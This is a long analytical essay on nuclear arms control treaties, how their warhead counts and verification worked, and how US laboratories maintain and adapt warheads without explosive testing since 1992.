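Meanwhile the growth in American weapons shifted to bombers. During the 1980s the Air Force put 1,600 cruise missiles on its B-52s. SALT II counted each of these aircraft once and allowed them an average of 28 cruise missiles each. Norris and Cochran estimate that 7,250 American strategic weapons were on alert at the end of 1989, over 2,100 more than in 1981. They say about two thirds of operational weapons were on alert, which implies a total of nearly 11,000.

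### Attributed warheads

START I was the first of these treaties to limit warheads directly. The State Department's *START Treaty* limits each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 attributed warheads, with no more than 4,900 of those warheads attributed to missiles.

"Attributed" means that the treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and counted every deployed missile of that type at that number, whatever it actually carried. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, counted as ten warheads. START I allowed 154 heavy missiles, half of the 308 that the Soviet Union had deployed, and at ten warheads each they accounted for 1,540 of the 4,900. Attribution meant that inspectors did not have to establish how many warheads each missile carried.

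The counting rule was far more lenient for bombers. An aircraft that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could hold. Norris and Cochran estimate that American bombers on alert during the Cold War carried about 22 weapons each. Defenders of the rule usually argued that bombers take hours to arrive and are therefore poor weapons for a surprise attack. But a country with 6,000 attributed warheads could have many more available.

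New START later changed the rule for missiles by counting the warheads actually on them, but it counted every deployed bomber as one warhead. The figures over time therefore mix several units:

| Date | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1989 | Nearly 11,000 | 11,540 | Estimated warheads on operational missiles and bombers |
| December 1994 | 8,824 | 9,568 (all former Soviet states) | Warheads attributed under START I |
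| December 2001 | 5,949 | 5,520 | Warheads attributed under START I |
| March 2012 | 1,737 | 1,492 | Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one per bomber |

The 1994 and 2001 figures come from the State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001), and the 2012 figures come from *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012). Some of the steep fall between the last two rows comes from the new way of counting, so the fall overstates how many weapons the two countries gave up.

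Total stockpiles are much larger than the recent treaty figures. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives more than 5,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia and more than 600 for China.

### Checking the numbers

Under SALT, each country verified the other's numbers with what the treaties call national technical means, chiefly satellites and stations that pick up signals from missile tests. Both promised not to interfere with these or hide weapons from them. These means were adequate for counting silos but could not show which missiles carried MIRVs, so every launcher of a type tested with MIRVs was counted as MIRVed.

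START I required much more openness. The two sides exchanged data on their weapons and bases, notified each other of changes, and allowed inspectors to check the declarations on site. They also shared telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends back during a test flight. Engineers could use these signals to work out how heavy a load a missile lifted and how many warheads it released, and so judge whether the number of warheads attributed to its type was reasonable. To hide missiles, a government would have had to make false declarations that were consistent with both inspections and satellite photographs.

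The results suggest that the system worked. In December 2001, before the formal exchange of final data, the State Department projected that Russia had 5,520 attributed warheads on 1,140 missiles and bombers. Russia reported 5,518 and 1,136 in a statement that the Acronym Institute published. In the same statement, Russia said it still had questions about how some other obligations were being met.

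The next agreement, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, shows why such rules mattered. It called for 1,700 to 2,200 warheads on each side by the end of 2012. Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia wanted definitions and counting rules like those in START, but the final treaty had none of its own. It also relied on START I for verification, so it had no means of verification after START I expired in 2009.

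New START restored inspections and data exchanges in 2011, but they ended before the treaty did. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States responded in kind. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials still judged that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. For 2024, however, they could say only that Russia was "probably close" to the warhead limit and may have slightly exceeded it at times. They could still rule out a large violation using satellites and intelligence, but could no longer reliably tell whether there had been a small one.

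### Deployed warheads and stored ones

New START (in the copy published by NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit) set limits of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The treaty counted the warheads a missile actually carried, so a missile that could hold eight but carried four counted as four. A country could therefore comply by "downloading", or moving some of each missile's warheads into storage. The United States has done this with its Minuteman IIIs, which once carried three warheads each and now carry one.

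Downloading is much cheaper than destroying missiles, and much easier to reverse. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads the United States could put back:

- Bombers could take up to 800 weapons, many of them within days or weeks, because hundreds are already in storage at the bomber bases.
- Submarine missiles could realistically take 400 to 500 more over many months, as each submarine returned to port in turn.
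- Land-based missiles could take up to about 400 more, but this would be slow and would need people and money that the Air Force is short of.

Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines, and hundreds of weapons to its bombers. If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, although the federation thinks that highly unlikely.

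New START's negotiators foresaw this kind of breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a prohibited capability before others can respond. Their main safeguard was the ceiling of 800, which stopped either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers. To comply, the US Navy disabled four tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, 56 in all. The tubes can be reopened, though the work would probably take months or years. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for reopening them after 1 March 2026.

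### How much did the treaties cause?

Bleek's *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions* reported that by December 2001 the two countries had cut their strategic arsenals by more than 40 per cent from the levels they declared in September 1990. The Cold War ended over the same period, so we can't simply attribute the cuts to START I.

Much of the Soviet reduction came before START I was in force. On Norris and Cochran's figures, the total fell by about 3,500 warheads between the end of 1989 and the end of 1994, and the treaty took effect only in December 1994. Some of this was presumably preparation for the treaty, which both sides had signed in 1991, but the Soviet Union had also collapsed and its successors were short of money. President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that all the American Minuteman IIs would come off alert, and they did so by the next day. When the reductions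 were complete, Secretary of State Colin Powell said in *On the Achievement of the Final Reductions under the START Treaty* (2001) that "we are now in a different era" because the two countries were no longer adversaries.

The treaty does, however, seem to have shaped the final numbers. The United States finished with 5,949 attributed warheads under a limit of 6,000. The former Soviet side finished with exactly the limit of 4,900 warheads on its missiles. Both were well below the ceiling of 1,600 missiles and bombers. If budgets and better relations had been the only influences, the two sides would probably not have stopped so close to the warhead limits.

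New START seems to have caused smaller reductions. In March 2012, a year after the treaty took effect, Russia had 494 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,492 counted warheads, both already below the limits that would become binding in 2018. The United States still had to remove 187 warheads and 112 missiles and bombers. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, a critique of the treaty, had argued that it might require removing as few as 150 warheads, and perhaps none because of how it counted bombers.

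The end of the Cold War probably accounts for most of the reductions, but the treaties influenced where each round of cuts stopped and gave each government reason to believe that the other was cutting too. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both countries also designed their current modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's levels.

### Research and modernisation

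None of these agreements limited warhead research, but they restricted some improvements to missiles. SALT II let each side test and deploy only one new type of land-based long-range missile, and barred them from enlarging a silo by more than 32 per cent when modernising it. START I capped the total payload of each side's missiles at 3,600 tonnes, which in practice constrained only the Soviet side, since the American total was about 2,200 tonnes in 1994. Apart from such specific rules, SALT II and later New START allowed modernisation and replacement.

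The Minuteman III shows how much a missile could be upgraded without affecting the totals capped by SALT I, SALT II or START I. Between December 1979 and February 1983 the Air Force fitted 300 of these missiles with the new W78, almost doubling the yield of each warhead from 170 to 335 kilotons. The number of launchers and the maximum of three warheads per missile stayed the same.

Production of the W88, the Trident II warhead, ended early because the Rocky Flats plant and the rest of the US production complex stopped operating around the end of 1989, not because of arms control. The United States had made only about 400 by then.

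If SALT and START slowed warhead research at all, they probably did so by reducing demand for new warheads, since there were fewer places to put them.

### After New START

In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe New START's main numerical limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump said the idea sounded good but let the treaty expire in February 2026 without accepting the offer. TRT World reported that he called instead for a "new, improved and modernised" agreement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor.

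The American case against extending New START rested on Russia's conduct and China's growing nuclear arsenal. Schneider (2026) argues in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* that an extension would have bound only the United States, because Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023. He also quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, who said that limits from 2010 were no longer relevant while another nuclear power was expanding its arsenal.

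The six months passed without progress. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited a source who said that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

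It is less clear whether either country has started to reload. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within days of the expiry that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. Admiral Rich Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, later said that "nothing's changed" since the treaty ended, according to TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry*. He was answering a question about land-based missiles, so the two reports may not conflict, but the Semafor report is thin evidence for such an important step. Correll added that the president would decide whether to put several warheads back on land-based missiles. The Air Force says it is ready to do so if told to, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

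American planners may be turning towards weapons that the treaties never counted. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a Pentagon review that gives a larger role to tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for regional wars. The review would also put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. That mission has historically driven much of the demand for strategic warheads, so the association thinks the change could weaken the case for a larger strategic arsenal.

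In Shenzhen in November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it has no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump wants China in any new agreement, though China has little reason to accept a ceiling while its arsenal is about an eighth the size of either of the others. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump said that when he asks Chinese officials to stop building, they ask whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing for me to do".

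## How did weapons laboratories work without nuclear explosions?

SALT and START had little effect on warhead research, but the end of nuclear testing forced American laboratories to change their methods. The United States exploded its last nuclear device on 23 September 1992, according to the Nevada National Security Site's *Smaller experiments, bigger discoveries*. Since then the laboratories have relied on smaller experiments, supercomputers and the records of more than 1,000 past tests. This programme, called stockpile stewardship, came from a political bargain as well as a scientific plan.

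### Fifteen tests that nobody carried out

Congress forced the halt with a law that President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed in October 1992. The law suspended testing for nine months and required a complete stop by 30 September 1996, provided that other countries had stopped by then. Between the suspension and the deadline, it allowed up to 15 tests to fix specific safety or reliability problems. Up to three of these could be joint tests with Britain, which had no test site of its own.

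The laboratories asked for all 15 tests. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) describes the spring 1993 meeting where they made their case to Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary. Frank von Hippel, who attended as an outside adviser, thought the proposals did not meet the law's conditions. A safety test had to involve adding a specific feature to an existing warhead, and the only new feature the laboratories proposed was a less sensitive chemical explosive for submarine warheads, which the Navy had already rejected. For a reliability test, the president had to certify that the test was vital to national security, but the laboratories did not seem to have specific doubts about any of their weapons.

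O'Leary was not convinced either. Von Hippel recalls that Al Narath, the director of Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, then said the laboratories "could see it your way" if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. The secretaries of defence and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed O'Leary's conclusion, but President Clinton accepted it. The United States carried out none of the 15 tests.

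Von Hippel had campaigned against testing and was writing more than 25 years later, so his account of the meeting needs some caution. But Clinton's announcement in July 1993 supports the main point. He said more tests could bring some improvements in safety and reliability, but not enough to justify losing influence over other countries' testing. The United States therefore stopped while its designers still had things to learn from explosions.

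Clinton also warned that he would prepare to resume testing if another country broke the moratorium. China tested that October and seven more times before the end of July 1996, but the United States did not resume testing.

### Why the limit became zero

The moratorium left open what a permanent treaty would prohibit. For 18 months American negotiators in Geneva sought an exemption for hydronuclear tests, which release no more nuclear energy than four pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT. The Pentagon wanted an allowance of 500 tons, which is one three-hundredth of the 1974 threshold but more than 250,000 times the hydronuclear limit. Clinton rejected both proposals, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Clinton to Seek Lasting End to All Nuclear Tests* (1995).

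The Pentagon wanted 500-ton tests only as a safeguard against a serious warhead fault. Robert Bell, Clinton's adviser on defence policy, explained why in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). All the agencies agreed that they would not need tests once the stewardship facilities were ready, in about ten years. The Pentagon worried that before then someone might find a fault in an indispensable warhead serious enough to require re-engineering the whole design. To check the repair, the laboratories would need a test that at least reached the fusion boosting of the weapon's primary, which would take a yield of about 500 tons.

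JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had just studied how much the laboratories could learn from small tests. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, considered several yields:

| Yield | What a test could show | JASON's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 pounds of TNT | Whether an accidental detonation of the chemical explosive would cause a nuclear yield | Unnecessary, because past test data could answer the question |
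| Up to 100 tons | Some of the fission process before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| Up to 500 tons | Whether boosting begins properly, which gives some confidence in the primary's full yield | Useful for the stockpile only if the tests continued indefinitely |
| Above about 10 kilotons | Whether a repair to a very serious fault had worked | Possibly necessary one day, in which case the United States could withdraw from the treaty |

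The judgement on 500-ton tests undermined the case for a temporary allowance. Suppose a laboratory tested a primary design in 1998 and replaced an ageing part in 2015. The factory might by then make the part differently, so the laboratory would need a new test to find out whether the rebuilt primary worked. An allowance for such tests would have to be permanent, and Drell and colleagues called a permanent allowance "tantamount to remaking a CTBT into a threshold test ban treaty".

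To keep the yield of a hydronuclear test very low, designers would have to change the primary drastically. The altered primary's behaviour would then reveal little about small changes in the performance of the real weapon.

Clinton announced the zero-yield decision on 11 August 1995. To address the Pentagon's worry, he set up a new annual certification of the stockpile and promised to consider leaving the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for a critical type of warhead. Diplomacy probably influenced the decision as much as JASON's technical advice. Bell said the chances of negotiating a 500-ton limit were "very remote", because any country in Geneva could block agreement. Russia was asking for a limit of tens of tons, and a zero limit gave the United States a simple reason to refuse.

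The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* objected that the physicist Sidney Drell, who chaired the JASON study, had also chaired a 1990 panel that found tests necessary, and had stood by that finding as late as 1992. Von Hippel adds that Drell still favoured some tests in 1993, but for the political reason that he thought the laboratory directors would not otherwise support a treaty in the Senate. Drell did change his view, but the two studies faced different circumstances. JASON assumed that the United States would develop no new nuclear designs, a policy that dated only from 1992, and that it would pay for a large stewardship programme.

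### How stewardship replaces a test

*The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes how a small team from the laboratories and the Energy Department planned the programme. Victor Reis, who led the team, calls the old method "build and test". A test could directly answer the most important question, whether the weapon worked. In *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), Joseph Martz, a Los Alamos engineer who started there in the 1980s, calls testing "the world's biggest shortcut" because designers did not have to understand every detail of how a weapon functioned.

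Without explosions, the laboratories have to study the process in parts and then put the parts together:

1. Experiments measure how materials behave and how individual stages of the process unfold.
2. Simulation codes combine the measurements into a model of the whole explosion.
3. Scientists use the codes to calculate the results of past nuclear tests, and compare the answers with the recorded data.
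4. Each year the laboratories assess every type of warhead, using the codes and inspections of weapons in the stockpile, and advise on whether any of them needs a nuclear test.

If the calculations don't match the old data, scientists have to find out which part of the model is wrong, often with a new experiment.

The National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations* estimates that a typical American weapon has about 6,000 components, and a test ban affects only the nuclear ones. Engineers can still test the electronics, the fuzes and the missile as often as they like.

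The work on ageing plutonium shows how the cycle operates. When the programme began, plutonium metal had existed for barely 50 years, so nobody knew how pits, the plutonium cores of primaries, would change over longer periods. Plutonium produces helium as it decays, and many experts expected the helium to form bubbles that would merge into larger voids and quickly weaken the metal.

Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore examined old plutonium from the stockpile. They also made samples that aged faster by adding a more radioactive form of plutonium, and modelled the damage on computers. They found bubbles but no voids. In 2006 they estimated that most types of pit would last 85 years or more, so the country did not urgently need to replace them all. But Reis and colleagues acknowledge that even in 2016 the laboratories lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when explosives compress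 it.

### Subcritical experiments

Only subcritical experiments can provide that kind of data directly. Scientists prevent a self-sustaining chain reaction by choosing the quantity and arrangement of the plutonium. During the few microseconds of the experiment, lasers measure how fast the plutonium's surface moves, and X-ray images show how its density changes and whether it collapses evenly.

The subcritical experiments take place in tunnels nearly 1,000 feet (300 metres) under the Nevada desert. Workers dug the first shaft for a nuclear test. In the early years, scientists used a separate alcove for each experiment and then filled it with grout. They now set off the explosives inside a steel vessel so that they can reuse the experiment room and the X-ray machine beside it. Workers later seal the vessel into a disused tunnel.

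The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for warheads, had carried out 34 of these experiments by 14 May 2024. NNSA (2024) stated that all complied with the zero-yield standard. The May 2024 experiment was still the latest publicly known one in November 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 42*. Los Alamos National Laboratory had planned to begin a new series in early 2026.

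There were 34 subcritical experiments in the 32 years after the last nuclear test, or about one a year, compared with about 20 explosions a year in the 1970s and 1980s. The experiments are slow to prepare, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Chronology of a subcrit* (2025) reports that one can take more than five years from beginning to end.

Better instruments have partly made up for the smaller number of experiments. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted an official as saying that the 27th experiment, Pollux, produced more data than all the earlier ones together. Michael Hanache, a scientist at the Nevada site, says one subcritical experiment now yields far more information than the old full-scale tests did. That may be true of the amount of data, but a subcritical experiment ends before a nuclear explosion would begin, so it can't directly show how boosting or the second stage of a weapon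 performs.

Two new machines should show more of what happens just before that point:

- ZEUS will send a burst of neutrons through plutonium as explosives compress it. The neutrons will split some of the plutonium atoms, which will then give off gamma rays. By measuring the gamma rays, scientists can work out how close the plutonium came to a self-sustaining chain reaction.
- Scorpius, an accelerator about 400 feet (120 metres) long, will take four X-ray images in rapid succession during the last part of the compression. The present X-ray machine does not show this part well enough to answer the laboratories' questions.

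Both projects are late. In 2023 the agency expected to complete ZEUS in fiscal year 2026 for at most $125.5 million. It now expects to finish in 2030 and spend $233 million, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), an audit for Congress. The estimate for Scorpius has risen from $1.8 billion to more than $2.2 billion, and its completion date has slipped from 2030 to 2033. Together with work on the tunnels, the two machines should cost about $3.3 billion.

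### Supercomputers, lasers and X-rays

In 1993 the programme's planners thought they had about ten years to build computers that could simulate a nuclear explosion in enough detail, because by then most of the remaining experts with experience of underground tests would have retired. The planners wanted a machine 10,000 times as fast as the best available, with a target of 100 teraflops, or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

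Moore's law, in the form that Reis and colleagues use, predicts that computing speed doubles every 18 months. Over ten years that gives:

2^(120 ÷ 18) ≈ 100 times

For computers to become 10,000 times faster in the same period, their speed had to double about every nine months. Waiting for faster processors would not achieve this, so the laboratories worked with manufacturers on machines that divided a calculation among thousands of processors. Reis and colleagues report that the programme met its milestones. By 2016 Livermore's Sequoia, with more than 1.5 million processor cores, ran at 17 petaflops (1.7×10¹⁶ FLOP/s), 170 times the original target.

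Livermore's El Capitan ranked first on the Top500 list of supercomputers in November 2024, at about 1.7 exaflops (1.7×10¹⁸ FLOP/s). That is 100 times Sequoia's speed and roughly 17,000 times the 1993 target. Nvidia and HPE are building more machines for Los Alamos. A single H100 chip now runs at about ten times that target, though at a lower numerical precision than the Top500 uses.

Older codes contained adjustable factors that designers tuned until the output matched data from a nuclear test. With more computing power, scientists could replace some of these factors with more realistic physics. They could also run hundreds of versions of a calculation to see which uncertainties affected the result most.

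The programme's large lasers and X-ray machines supply other measurements that these codes need. At Los Alamos, an X-ray facility called DARHT photographs full-scale implosions from two directions, using a material that cannot sustain a chain reaction instead of weapons plutonium. Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which cost $3.5 billion, aims 192 lasers at a fuel pellet about a millimetre in radius to create temperatures and pressures like those in an exploding weapon. It was the first facility to achieve fusion ignition, in which the fusion reaction releases more energy than the lasers deliver. Sandia's Z machine studies similar conditions with very large electrical pulses. Private companies are also entering this field. In August 2026, the agency signed a cooperation agreement with Pacific Fusion, which was starting work on a fusion research campus in Albuquerque (NNSA, 2026).

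### What stewardship costs

The laboratories got the bargain that Narath had proposed. Reis's team estimated that stewardship would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing programme it replaced had cost. The White House then made the budget office give the Energy Department's weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year and let the laboratories decide how to spend much of it. Each laboratory also got a major new facility. Von Hippel calls the ignition facility a lifeline for Livermore, which some officials had considered redundant after the Cold War.

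Spending has since grown substantially, and by 2019 it was well above Cold War levels, even though the number of operational weapons had fallen by about 80 per cent. For fiscal year 2025 the president requested $19.9 billion for all nuclear weapons activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*. In 2025 prices, the original estimate was roughly $9 billion to $11 billion a year.

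The larger figure also covers modernising warheads and rebuilding factories, so the two are not directly comparable. Von Hippel blames part of the increase on poor management and thinks it unfair to attribute all of it to stewardship. Still, stopping nuclear tests clearly did not save the United States money.

The government has no reliable estimate of the future cost of the science. In 2024 the agency listed 46 facilities that it wanted to maintain, improve or build over the next 20 years. The organisations that run its sites estimated that the additional scientific staff would cost $1.2 billion a year. The agency considered the underlying data unreliable, and GAO found that the sites had interpreted the request differently.

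### Why the old tests still matter

Simulations can be wrong even on better computers. Don Haynes, who oversees Los Alamos's work in Nevada, wrote in the laboratory's magazine that he had learned from experience how easily simulation codes produce wrong results (Los Alamos National Laboratory, winter 2025). He recommends constraining the codes with good experimental data, collected as close as possible to real conditions. He also wants experiments that combine many parts of a weapon, because the parts can interact in ways that nobody predicted from studying them separately.

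A simple example shows why distance from the data matters. Suppose that two codes predict the same quantity from one input. The first squares the input, and the second raises 2 to the power of the input. Scientists have test results only for inputs of 2 and 4:

| Input | First code | Second code | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | None |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 64 | 256 | None |

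Both codes match the tests perfectly. Between the tests, at 3, they nearly agree, so it hardly matters which is right. At 8, one prediction is four times the other, and the existing data can't show which to believe. AI developers face a similar problem when they use small training runs to predict the results of a much larger one.

When Livermore planned the National Ignition Facility, the best codes indicated that its lasers could ignite the fuel. After years of attempts, they had still not done so by 2016. Scientists found that small flaws distorted the implosion far more than they had expected. Even the plastic membrane that held the fuel pellet in place, about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, caused substantial disturbances. The scientists were capable and had excellent computers, but they were predicting something that nobody had yet done in a laboratory.

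The archive of past warhead tests provides the data that the ignition scientists lacked. It includes 928 tests in Nevada alone, and Los Alamos still uses the results to check and improve its models. JASON based its confidence in the stockpile partly on the most useful part of the archive, about 150 tests of modern weapon types in the 20 years before its study.

The archive has gaps. Only a small fraction of the designs the laboratories tested were identical to those that entered service. Nearly all the stockpile weapons they exploded in the last decade of testing were newly made, so the archive contains little about old weapons. The laboratories also never tested any design enough to calculate its reliability statistically, or to cover all the conditions in which it might have to work. Designers filled these gaps with calculations even while they could still test, on computers that were often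 primitive by modern standards.

The National Academies concluded from this history that more nuclear tests would add little to the maintenance of existing warheads. Inspections could detect ageing parts, and factories could replace them with parts close to the tested originals. The academies accepted that, without testing, the United States could not certify new nuclear designs as confidently as its existing weapons. It could still put tested nuclear components into new delivery systems, as long as the changes stayed within the range that past tests supported.

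## Did the end of explosive testing stop new warheads?

Whether the end of explosive testing stopped new warheads depends on how much of a weapon has to change before it counts as new. The United States has not put a new nuclear design into service since its last test in September 1992. But it has since rebuilt old warheads, given several of them new military uses and started work on two that it will build from scratch. France went further and deployed two types of warhead that it had never exploded in their final form.

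A test ban affects only the nuclear part of a weapon, so the most useful measure of how new a warhead is is how far that part departs from an explosively tested design. The work since 1992 falls into three groups by that measure.

| Group | Weapon | What changed | Nuclear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | W87, W88 and W76 refurbishments | Ageing parts | Tested design |
| New uses | B61-11 (1997) | Hardened case for burrowing | Taken from the B61-7 |
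| New uses | W76-1 (2008) | More capable fuze | Refurbished W76 |
| New uses | W76-2 (2019) | Much lower yield | W76, probably with the second stage disabled |
| New uses | B61-12 (2021) | Guided tail | Refurbished B61-4 |
| Newly built | Reliable Replacement Warhead (cancelled 2009) | Whole warhead | New design around a tested primary |
| Newly built | W87-1 (planned for the early 2030s) | Whole warhead | New parts, tested design |
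| Newly built | W93 (planned for the mid-2030s) | Whole warhead | To be based on tested designs |
| Newly built | French TNA (2009) and TNO (2016) | Whole warhead | Tested concept, untested final version |

### Maintenance

Most of the American work belongs to the first group. Between 2008 and 2018, for example, factories refurbished the W76, the most common warhead on American submarines, so that it could stay in service for several more decades.

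Rebuilt parts always differ slightly from the originals. The National Academies judged in 2002 that this mattered little, because the warheads in the American stockpile tolerate small variations and past tests had validated simple ways to give their primaries more margin. The physicist Richard Garwin worried more about deliberate changes. In *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* (1997), he warned against changing a material or process, such as casting plutonium parts instead of rolling them, and then relying on computers to show that the result was equivalent. On this view, the safest course without testing is to copy old warheads as exactly as possible.

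### New uses for old designs

In 1985 Los Alamos told Congress that continued testing would help develop warheads that burrow into the ground. The Air Force got one, the B61-11, in 1997 without a nuclear test. Engineers put the nuclear parts of an existing bomb, the B61-7, into a hardened steel case that can dig a few metres into the ground before the bomb explodes. Even a shallow underground explosion sends much more energy into the earth than one above the surface, so the B61-11, with a yield of about 400 kilotons, could replace an older nine-megaton bomb for destroying bunkers.

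The B61-12 gains its advantage from accuracy. It has a guided tail and a maximum yield of about 50 kilotons. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its yield, so for bombs of 400 and 50 kilotons the ratio of distances is:

(400 ÷ 50)^(1/3) = 2

A 50-kiloton bomb exerts about the same pressure on its target as a 400-kiloton bomb that lands twice as far away. Better guidance can therefore make up for a much smaller yield, and engineers can test guidance by dropping bombs that contain no nuclear material.

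The W76 also became more useful against hard targets when the Navy refurbished it, although its yield did not increase. An ordinary fuze explodes a warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead flying slightly too far passes over the target and explodes beyond it. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude as it descends and, if it is going to overshoot, explodes it earlier, while it is still above the target. Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol, three critics of the programme, estimated in 2017 that the fuze had roughly tripled the killing power of the American missile force.

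The W76-2, which went to sea at the end of 2019, gives submarines a weapon of perhaps five to eight kilotons to counter Russia's smaller nuclear weapons. The government hasn't published the design, but outside analysts think engineers disabled the second stage of a W76 so that only the primary explodes. That would be a modest departure from past experience, since designers had already exploded many primaries.

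These weapons gave the armed forces new options. Simulating nuclear explosions contributed little to most of the weapons, because the improvements were mainly to their cases, tails and fuzes.

### Warheads built from scratch

The Reliable Replacement Warhead was the most ambitious American attempt at a new design. It would have traded some of the light weight and compactness of Cold War warheads for wider margins, so that small errors in manufacture or calculation would matter less. In 2007 the government chose a Livermore design that drew on a primary the laboratory had tested but never deployed. The JASON scientists reviewed the plan that year and found that certification without a nuclear test was not yet assured. Congress refused to fund development, and the Obama administration ended the project in 2009, so we don't know whether the laboratories could have certified the warhead.

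The W87-1 is more conservative. It will replace the W78, an older warhead for land-based missiles that lacks the W87's less sensitive explosive. The academies had explained in 2002 that adding this explosive to an older primary would require a new primary design, which could not be done without testing. The only way around this was to use a primary already tested with the explosive. Nearly all the W87-1's parts will be new, including the plutonium pit, but its primary follows the tested design of the W87. Los Alamos completed the first pit for the stockpile in October 2024.

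Less is known about the W93, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Energy Department says it will base the weapon on tested designs and won't need an explosive test.

France has come closest to fielding a new design without testing it. In 1995 President Jacques Chirac ended a French moratorium and ordered a final series of tests. Hall recalls that France and China strained the test ban talks by announcing they needed more explosions first. France carried out six tests by January 1996, then closed its test site permanently.

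Some of those explosions tested a "robust" design concept, heavier than the older French warheads but less sensitive to small changes. Designers then used computers, X-ray machines and lasers to develop two warheads from it. The TNA entered service on air-launched missiles in 2009, and the TNO on submarine missiles in 2016.

France had relied heavily on testing until then. According to Garwin, it reportedly used about 22 explosions to develop each warhead model, compared with about six in the United States, though Von Hippel and colleagues had put the American figure nearer ten. Six final tests would have been too few to develop a new French warhead the old way, but they established a robust design that France could then build on through calculation.

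The French case shows that a state can certify a new warhead by simulation if it has tested a similar one. It doesn't show that a state could do so without such a test. Nor does it show that the two French warheads would work as predicted, since no one has exploded either.

### What small explosions would add

A state that secretly broke the ban would want to keep its explosions small, so the academies asked in 2002 what tests of different sizes could achieve. Their answer depended heavily on how many tests the country had conducted before:

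| Yield of the tests | State with little experience | State with much experience |
|---|---|---|
| None (subcritical experiments) | Simple, heavy fission weapons | The same, plus limited insight into boosted weapons |
| Up to 0.1 tons | Accident-safety tests, with difficulty | Accident-safety tests; checks on an unboosted weapon of about 10 tons |
| 0.1 to 10 tons | Accident-safety tests | Checks on an unboosted weapon of about 100 tons |
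| 10 tons to 1–2 kilotons | Slightly lighter and more efficient unboosted weapons | Compact weapons of up to 1–2 kilotons; partial development of a primary |
| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Boosted weapons; eventually some primaries and small two-stage weapons | The same, with less delay |
| Above 20 kilotons | Eventually, large two-stage weapons | New types of boosted and two-stage weapon |

They expected tests below about ten tons to escape detection and tests above one or two kilotons to be hard to hide. Tests between those yields are therefore the most worrying, and experience helps most in that range.

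An experienced laboratory learns more from a small test because it can interpret the result with a model it has already checked against hundreds of explosions. A beginner might measure the same 100-ton yield and still not know whether a boosted version would work.

The academies studied the subject again in 2012, and *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarises their findings. Tests below 100 tons could help a country check safety and develop small unboosted weapons. Tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could help it improve its implosion designs, validate some untested ones and prove compact weapons. These capabilities do not include developing a new large thermonuclear warhead.

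Garwin made a similar distinction for countries that had never tested. They could build a simple uranium bomb with reasonable confidence, because the Hiroshima design worked without a prior test. A basic implosion weapon would be harder and a boosted one harder still, and they would have very little confidence in a two-stage weapon.

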